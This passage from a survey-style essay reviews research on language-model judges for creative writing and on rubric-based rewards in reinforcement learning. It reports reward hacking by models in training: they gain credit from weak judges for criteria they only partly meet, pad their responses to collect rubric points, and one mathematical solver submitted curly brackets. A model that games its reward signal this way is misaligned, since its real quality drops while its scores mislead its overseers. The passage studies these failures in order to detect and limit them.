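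After cleaning, the dataset had 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. The cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. When Fein and colleagues trained a small judge on 1.03 million pairs not balanced for length, its accuracy levelled off at 70%, and it mostly picked the longer story. With 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to when the stories were posted, accuracy levelled off at 65%.

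One type of judge they trained was a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each story a score *r* and predicts

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*_B − *r*_A))

If A scores 5 and B scores 4, the predicted chance that A wins is 73%, the same as if they scored 105 and 104. Only the difference matters, so no particular score means "good", and someone who wants a success detector has to choose a cutoff using information that isn't in the pairs.

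| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley–Terry model | 78% |
| Trained model that names the winner | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained model | 73% |
| Trained model that explains its choice first | 72% |
| Small untrained open models | Mostly 56% to 60% |

Guessing scores 50%. With 2,480 pairs, a five-point lead is very unlikely to be luck, though newer general models might close it. Part of such a lead could come from knowing that the task is to predict votes, since a judge might otherwise pick the story it considers better written. Fein and colleagues partly allowed for this by trying several prompts on the untrained models, including some that asked directly for the story with more upvotes, and keeping the most accurate prompt for each model family.

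### Does the advantage travel?

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves. Winners often had a twist, a clever punchline or unexpected humour. In one winner, a tyrannical queen defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losers were often dry or confusing, but they weren't typically ungrammatical or incoherent, so a program that only caught mistakes would have missed most of the difference.

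A preference for punchlines suits a forum where people quickly read and vote on short stories, which averaged 550 words in the test. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, according to sources that Fein and colleagues cite, and people also upvote for social reasons that have little to do with the writing. While 78% is not a bad result for predicting votes on r/WritingPrompts, using the judge for bedtime stories or literary novels is risky because nobody tested it on them.

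Fein and colleagues tested the judge once with other readers. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and used their best Bradley–Terry model to pick the best and worst. Then 46 British and American crowd workers compared the two, with 10 to 13 people per pair. The workers chose the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

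The specialised judge kept its lead, which is better than many robot detectors did outside their own laboratories. But 57% is low for comparing the top and bottom of 64 stories, which should be much easier than comparing two stories that Reddit readers had both upvoted. Both the readers and the writers had changed, so the drop could come from crowd workers having different tastes or from the judge misjudging AI-written prose. Having the same workers vote on the original Reddit pairs would help separate these explanations.

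### Eleven qualities and one judge

An August 2026 study by Tutone and colleagues used ratings instead of comparisons. They took 100 stories at random from a collection of r/WritingPrompts stories and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 each. 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. They provided 441 evaluations, or about 2.2 per story.

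The model judge was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. It rated each quality in a fresh conversation, because early trials showed that its score for one quality influenced the next. On the human-written stories, the Kendall correlation between the judge's scores and people's was above 0.30 for only one of the eleven qualities, elaboration (the amount of detail), where it was 0.31. The correlation was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise.

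The judge's scores were even less informative for the AI-written stories. It gave every story a perfect 5 on six qualities, including originality and creativity, so those scores can't be used to rank the stories. People rated the same stories 3.18 on average for originality.

Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards AI writing. Its scores favoured the AI-written stories on all eleven qualities, and on most of them by much more than people's scores did. For novelty, the judge's gap was 0.70 points and the volunteers' was 0.15. For creativity, though, the gaps were almost identical, at 0.10 and 0.11. The judge had given the human-written stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, which left little room for the AI-written ones to score higher.

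The human ratings were also noisy. If two volunteers' ratings of a story typically correlate at 0.2, even a perfect judge can expect a correlation of only about 0.6 with scores averaged over 2.2 ratings per story, or roughly 0.4 on Kendall's scale. A result of 0.31 would then be respectable. This noise can't easily explain the result for surprise unless the volunteers' ratings of surprise were close to random, and it is unrelated to the long row of perfect scores.

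Translation may help explain why the volunteers found the human and AI stories so similar. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read every story in English or Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written stories, so anyone who read those in Italian was reading a model's prose.

The judge in the study also seemed to base its creativity ratings on different qualities than people did. People's ratings correlated most closely with novelty, originality, surprise, value, effectiveness and authenticity, while the judge's correlated most closely with elaboration and not at all with surprise. A writing model that used this judge's ratings as its reward could score higher by adding adjectives than by changing the ending. But Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, which was older than most of the models whose stories it rated, so their result may understate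 how well the best current models can judge creativity.

### Good at ranking systems, poor at ranking stories

Model judges look much better in Chhun and colleagues' experiments, which used 1,056 stories, most of them by older language models such as GPT-2. The overall correlation between model and human ratings, calculated across individual stories, was moderate to weak. The system-level correlation, which compares the average ratings of each writing system, was very high.

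Both can be true of the same judge, because averaging removes errors that vary from story to story. Imagine several writing systems whose average quality differs by half a point (as a standard deviation), while the stories within each system differ by one point. The judge's score for a story is its quality plus a random error of two points. Across single stories, the correlation between score and quality is

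√(1.25 / (1.25 + 4)) = 0.49

With 100 stories per system, the variance of the error in each average shrinks from 4 to 0.04. The correlation between the systems' average scores and their average quality becomes

√(0.26 / (0.26 + 0.04)) = 0.93

So a judge that would often pick the wrong one of two stories can put the systems in almost the right order.

This averaging works only if the judge's errors don't depend on which system wrote the story. If a judge adds half a point to everything written in a polished, detailed style, systems that write that way will get inflated averages, and scoring more stories will only make people more confident in the wrong ranking. The systems also have to differ enough for the judge to tell them apart. Chhun and colleagues' older systems varied a lot in quality, but Tutone and colleagues' judge gave five modern models the same perfect score on several qualities,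 and averaging identical scores can't help rank them.

Chhun and colleagues also found that adding detailed guidelines for each mark to the prompt didn't necessarily improve the ratings. The judges were very consistent when asked again. Their differences from people came more from stable preferences than from random error, so a repeated verdict is no evidence that people would agree with it.

A judge like this can be good enough for choosing between two writing models. Filtering single stories or rewarding them one at a time is harder, because the verdict on each story has to be reliable without any averaging. Chakrabarty and colleagues tried three models available in 2023 on their 14 tests and found that the models' correlations with the experts were close to zero.

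### Learning one reader's taste

If disagreement between readers is the problem, a builder could narrow the domain as far as possible by predicting a single reader's verdicts. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, tried this with five of Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests. Each of the 48 stories had three expert verdicts per test, which gave 720 examples.

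The experts had written a short explanation for each verdict. The method measures how much an explanation changes a model's mind:

curiosity score = (score with the expert's explanation) − (score with only the expert's identity)

Suppose the model gives a story a score of 0.4, slightly in favour of calling it original. After it reads the expert's complaint that the amnesia plot is a cliché, the score falls to −1.1. The curiosity score is the change, −1.5. A second model receives the story, the question and the curiosity score, and predicts the expert's verdict.

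With the curiosity score, the largest model reached a kappa of 0.43 with the experts' verdicts, compared with 0.17 for the same base model trained more conventionally to write a verdict and an explanation. The experts' agreement with one another across all 14 tests was also about 0.43. GPT-5, which saw one example of an expert's verdicts, identified only 26% of the stories that the expert passed, while the personalised judge identified 85%. However, the expert had failed 43% of the stories that GPT-5 passed and 48% of those that the personalised judge passed.

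This judge may not have learned anyone's taste. The formula needs the expert's explanation, and an explanation that calls the plot a cliché nearly reveals the verdict. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues describe the finished judge as taking only the story and the question, so it is unclear where the explanation for a new story would come from. If the test used the experts' own explanations, it measured how well a model can infer a verdict from a written justification of it.

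The data also doesn't reliably identify individual experts. It labels them 1, 2 and 3 for every story, but ten people did the original assessments, so at least one label must mix several people's tastes. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues found that removing the part of the training that identifies the expert made no difference, which is consistent with the labels carrying little information about individuals.

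A more convincing test would collect a few hundred verdicts from one editor, train a model on the earlier ones, and use it to predict the later ones from the stories alone. It should also compare this model with one trained on many editors' verdicts. Predicting one editor's verdicts removes the disagreement between people but leaves far fewer examples to learn from, so the model trained on many editors might still be more accurate.

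### Judges that explain their preferences

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, instead kept a shared standard and trained the judge to write an analysis before choosing. Professional screenwriters compared over 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same pairs and explained its choices, and the researchers kept about 1,400 explanations where it agreed with the screenwriters whichever story it saw first. They trained their model to imitate these explanations, then rewarded it for choosing the right story in other pairs, some labeled by screenwriters and some on which several strong models agreed.

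On 500 new pairs, this judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 54.1% for a Bradley–Terry judge of the same size. The margin of error on each figure is about four points, so the lead over the general models is probably real but not large.

Explanations seem to help here, whereas in LitBench they lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. The difference may lie in the training, since LitBench's explaining judge only imitated another model's reasoning. After imitation alone, Li and colleagues' judge scored 63.1%, about the same as Claude. It gained the other five points in a second stage, where it learned which reasoning led to correct choices. Their Bradley–Terry judge, trained on far fewer human preferences than LitBench's, was also barely better than guessing, so it was easy to beat.

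A judge that is wrong about a third of the time can still be useful in training. Li and colleagues used their explaining judge to train a story-writing model. People preferred its stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59.1% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25.4%. They also preferred its stories 62.7% of the time to those from a model trained the same way but with the weaker Bradley–Terry judge as its reward. Many of the judge's mistakes probably cancelled out over thousands of comparisons, as with ranking systems.

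During training, the judge compared each new story with another that the model had written for the same request, and the story earned +1 if it won and −1 if it lost. This relative reward is enough to make stories better on average, even though it doesn't establish which ones are good. Li and colleagues caution that their judge reflects its annotators' preferences and may not fit other cultures or kinds of writing.

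*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) surveys work that applies theories of narrative to language models. It recommends that researchers stop pursuing a single benchmark of narrative quality and instead develop measures for individual attributes of a story, based on those theories. Whether the narrator is reliable, for example, is a narrower question than whether the story is good, and readers can point to passages that support their answers. But a detector that answers many such questions still needs a rule for combining the answers, and the parent and the magazine editor would want different rules.

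## Can a rubric make an open-ended task checkable?

A rubric combines weighted answers to several narrow questions into a score. This can make open-ended responses much easier to judge, at least in medicine and science, where most of the experiments took place. But after a model trains on a rubric, a high score is weaker evidence of a good response, because the model can also raise its score by exploiting gaps in the criteria and mistakes by the judge.

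### One verdict becomes several

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have the worst headache of their life and that it came on within a minute. If a model judge only has to say whether the response is good, the judge must decide what matters. A rubric written for this one prompt might contain three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to get emergency care now | 5 |
| Mentions other warning signs, such as a stiff neck | 3 |
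| States a definite diagnosis | −4 |

The judge records *g* = 1 for each criterion that is true of the response and *g* = 0 for the others. A negative weight marks something the response should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

score = [Σ₊ *w* × *g* + Σ₋ |*w*| × (1 − *g*)] / Σ |*w*|

Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. A response that recommends emergency care, leaves out the other warning signs and doesn't state a diagnosis scores (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. An empty response still scores 4/12, or 0.33, because it doesn't state a diagnosis either.

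If a score of 0.5 counts as a success, a response that never mentions emergency care can pass by meeting the other two criteria, which are worth 7/12, or about 0.58. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking some criteria as essential. A response that fails an essential criterion scores zero, even if it meets all the others.

The argument for splitting a verdict into specific criteria is that a judge can answer "Does this response recommend seeing a doctor?" more consistently than "Is this response good?" Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) add in *Compute as Teacher* that anyone can inspect which criteria a response failed, and that the response's exact wording and length should affect the verdict less.

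Partial credit also helps with training, which often works by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight responses, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that all eight fail. A pass-or-fail reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, but a graded reward can still favour the best of the failures. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) found that a graded reward distinguished between responses in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward.

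### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Language models wrote a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

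Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using the rubric. In the explicit version, the judge gave a verdict on each criterion and a formula added up the verdicts. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response a single score from 1 to 10. They compared these with two baselines that had no rubric. In Direct-Likert, the judge scored the response from 1 to 10, and in Reference-Likert it could also see the reference answer.

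"Rubrics as Rewards" tested its trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written grading criteria, and on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The best rubric method beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 26.2% would count as 31%. The gains over Reference-Likert were small.

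In another experiment, they trained on 3,500 of HealthBench's own conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct score | 23.9% |
| Score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer without a rubric produced about two thirds of the total improvement. The rubrics also contained information from the reference answers, so the comparison with Direct-Likert overstates the benefit of the rubric format.

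The implicit version did best overall, even though its judge gives one broad verdict. So these results support giving the judge a list of what matters, but they don't show that adding up separate verdicts is better than one well-informed verdict. Rubrics written for each prompt also did better than a fixed set of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise.

### Should experts write the criteria?

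The physician-written and model-written rubrics differ by only 1.1 points in the table, which could easily be chance with 1,000 test conversations. Jayalath and colleagues also removed the reference answers. A model answered each question eight times, and a copy of it combined the responses into one and wrote at least five yes-or-no criteria based on the result. Training on these criteria worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics for two of the three models they tested. For all three, it worked better than training on a judge's direct decision about whether a response matched the combined one.

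Writing a rubric can take a lot of expert work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), reports that HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write its 48,562 criteria.

However, the survey also cites a benchmark of 1,147 hard comparisons on which human-written rubrics made judges about 27% more accurate than model-written ones. The models tended to write criteria about format and length, and neglected whether the advice was safe or feasible. A bad rubric can be worse than none. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

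These results are compatible, since model-written rubrics might be adequate on average but still fail on comparisons chosen for their difficulty. The models used by Gunjal and colleagues also had reference answers to work from, so their best rubrics contained expert knowledge even though no expert wrote them.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades, then turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against expert labels they had set aside. Training a small model with the rubric and an automatic measure of search quality improved its search results by up to 6% over training with pass-or-fail rewards. But they ran the experiment on general questions with known answers, so it provides little evidence about financial tasks that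 have no answer key.

### Criteria for programs and criteria for judges

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. One criterion requires the response to recommend about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Another requires it to explain why the patient shouldn't get the full calculated dose of 780 units at once. Once a model has found the recommended dose in the text, a program can compare it with 150. No simple program can check whether the explanation is adequate, so that criterion needs a judge.

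Yu and colleagues built this division into a system for grading answers to questions about images. For a checkable criterion, a language model extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a list, and a fixed program compares it with the right answer. For the rest, a model judge gives no, half or full credit. The extracting model isn't given the right answer, so it can't copy it. Neither model is given the image, because it might then fill in details missing from the response.

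The two types are easy to confuse. Suppose the criterion is that the response correctly describes a man in a red hat standing to the left of a bicycle. A builder could have the extracting model output "true" or "false" and let a program check for "true", but then the model would be judging the response and the program would add nothing. Yu and colleagues allow programs to check only values that appear in the response.

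On three training sets, their method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with rewards based only on checkable answers. They used those same benchmarks to select the best saved version of each model, so the scores for both methods are probably a little high.

### A high score for a poor response

The weights in a rubric are value judgments, even though they look objective. The earlier headache response scored 0.75. A second response that recommends emergency care and mentions the other warning signs, but also states a definite diagnosis, would score (5 + 3 + 0)/12, or 0.67. If the rubric's author had given the diagnosis a weight of −2 instead of −4, the first response would score 0.70 and the second 0.80. The order depends on whether an overconfident diagnosis is worse than a missing warning sign, and two careful doctors could disagree about that.

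Weights may matter less for training than this example suggests. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained model's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. The researchers suspect that models are bad at predicting which mistakes to warn against.

The wording of a criterion can also cause scoring errors. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a response that "does not mention the risks" of giving the full dose too quickly. The explicit version of the method adds points for every pitfall criterion that the judge marks as true, so a response that omits the risks would gain points if the judge read the criterion literally.

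Criteria that nobody thought to write down are a bigger problem. Chen and colleagues report that 39.4% of the criteria in one benchmark of research reports covered things that users expect but don't ask for. They also cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible goal that the list doesn't predict at all. The proof is mainly a reason not to use one list for every task, and it doesn't show that a particular rubric will fail on the prompt it was written for.

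A list of criteria may be the wrong way to judge some work. A legal argument, for example, can include every required point and still be badly put together. In a study of legal tasks that the survey describes, the rank correlation with the true order of quality was 0.908 when judges compared documents in pairs, but only 0.150 when they scored them with rubrics.

### Hacking the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's improvement on rubrics was real. They trained copies of the same model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

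Before training, they compared several judges' verdicts on individual criteria with the majority vote of the panel:

| Judge | Medicine: wrongly accepted | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly accepted | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

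These are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive and false negative rates are higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, and calculated what share all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Larger models trained with the weak judge showed the same pattern.

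On HealthBench, which served as a separate check, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. This resembles the mathematical solver that learned to submit curly brackets, except that here the judge accepted responses that nearly met a criterion or only appeared to meet it.

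The wrongly accepted criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the criterion had several parts and the response satisfied only some of them. In the second, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied. In the third, the response was on the right topic but didn't make the required point, as when "see a doctor soon" gets credit for recommending emergency care. The strong judge made the three kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

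The panel isn't a perfect standard, though. On a separate set of responses labelled by medical and science experts, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weighs passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, which is as good as the panel. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. It was worse by either standard, but an expert might have accepted some of the credit that the panel rejected.

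### Hacking the rubric

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the untrained medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise. Their overall quality was 1.02 points lower. A likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model can collect most of the points by adding material, and the trained model's responses were 2.8 times as long.

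I would put less weight on the overall preference than on the drop in accuracy. The judges without rubrics were still instructed to score conciseness and accuracy, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate response. So the experiment partly compares two sets of criteria. No people took part in it. The link between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer responses is only a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge.

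### The same rubric with five judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (October 2026) showed in *Judging the Judges* that the choice of judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics with five different judges. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the best judge produced about twice as much improvement as the worst. On GPQA-Diamond, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

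No judge was the best in every field. DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly the best judge for medicine but the worst for science. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, was the best for medicine, ahead of their strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

The two studies used different models and rubrics, which may explain why their results conflict. Liu and colleagues also had each judge give one overall score, so a judge that often misreads individual criteria might still have ranked responses well. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which could have favoured models trained on its verdicts, but another grader ranked the models similarly.

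Response length also affected the comparison. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of the trained model's responses reached the limit in a test that cut them off at about 4,000 characters. The trained model scored 0.208 on that test, below the untrained model's 0.266. With a much higher limit, the same trained model scored 0.322 on HealthBench.

Some of the differences between judges may also be luck. The margins of error for HealthBench don't include variation between training runs, which could be large. The science scores are more reliable in this respect, because each judge's score is an average of five runs.

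### Better judges, several judges and experts

The simplest response to these problems is to use a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, this cut the loss of overall quality by more than half in both medicine and science. However, a stronger judge doesn't help with criteria missing from the rubric, and the one in these experiments cost much more to run.

Using several judges works only with a careful method of combining their scores. Liu and colleagues found that averaging two judges' scores gave a HealthBench result of 0.307, between the results for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Ignoring the roughly 5% of responses on which the two judges disagreed most raised the result to 0.347. With another pair of judges, they also gave more weight to the more confident judge and reached 0.364. On GPQA-Diamond, their best combination scored 0.412, which wasn't significantly better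 than the best single judge.

The method is sensitive to how many responses it ignores. In a smaller test, ignoring 2% lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while ignoring 5% raised it to 0.330. This pattern would be strange unless chance plays a large part. Liu and colleagues warn that the ignored responses may include cases where one judge noticed a danger that the other missed.

A deterministic check can fix a problem that is easy to measure. When Liu and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average response from the model trained with GPT-4o-mini shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the model's score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. A similar penalty for false statements would be much harder to write, because a program would have to identify which statements are false.

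Finally, experts can regrade a sample of responses. Bansal and colleagues did this before training, but as with mathematical checkers, it is worth repeating during training. This wouldn't take many labels. If experts checked 100 newly credited criteria near the start and 100 near the end, a rise from 39% to 65% would be about twice the margin of error, assuming the criteria were independent. The experts should also judge some responses without seeing the rubric, because otherwise they could miss the same things its author missed.

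Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write responses, and measure how likely the same model is to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood should rise as the model learns. With the weak judge, it stopped rising around when the panel's scores peaked, even though the training reward was still going up. A builder could use this signal to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric describes a good response.

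### What a rubric leaves unsolved

A rubric helps most with the unclear criterion, one of the three sources of difficulty in detecting success. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, the untrained medical model scored 75% of the available points when it could read the rubric. Without the rubric, it scored well below that throughout its training with the weak judge. The model could do much of what the physicians' question required, but the question alone didn't specify which points would count. A rubric makes that choice explicit, but the choice may still be wrong, and a rubric for a story may only record one editor's taste.

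A rubric also makes misreading less likely because each question is narrower, although judges still accept criteria that are only partly met. It helps little when evidence is missing. "Every dose in the response is safe for this patient" is a clear criterion, but a judge can't apply it if the conversation never mentions the patient's kidney disease.
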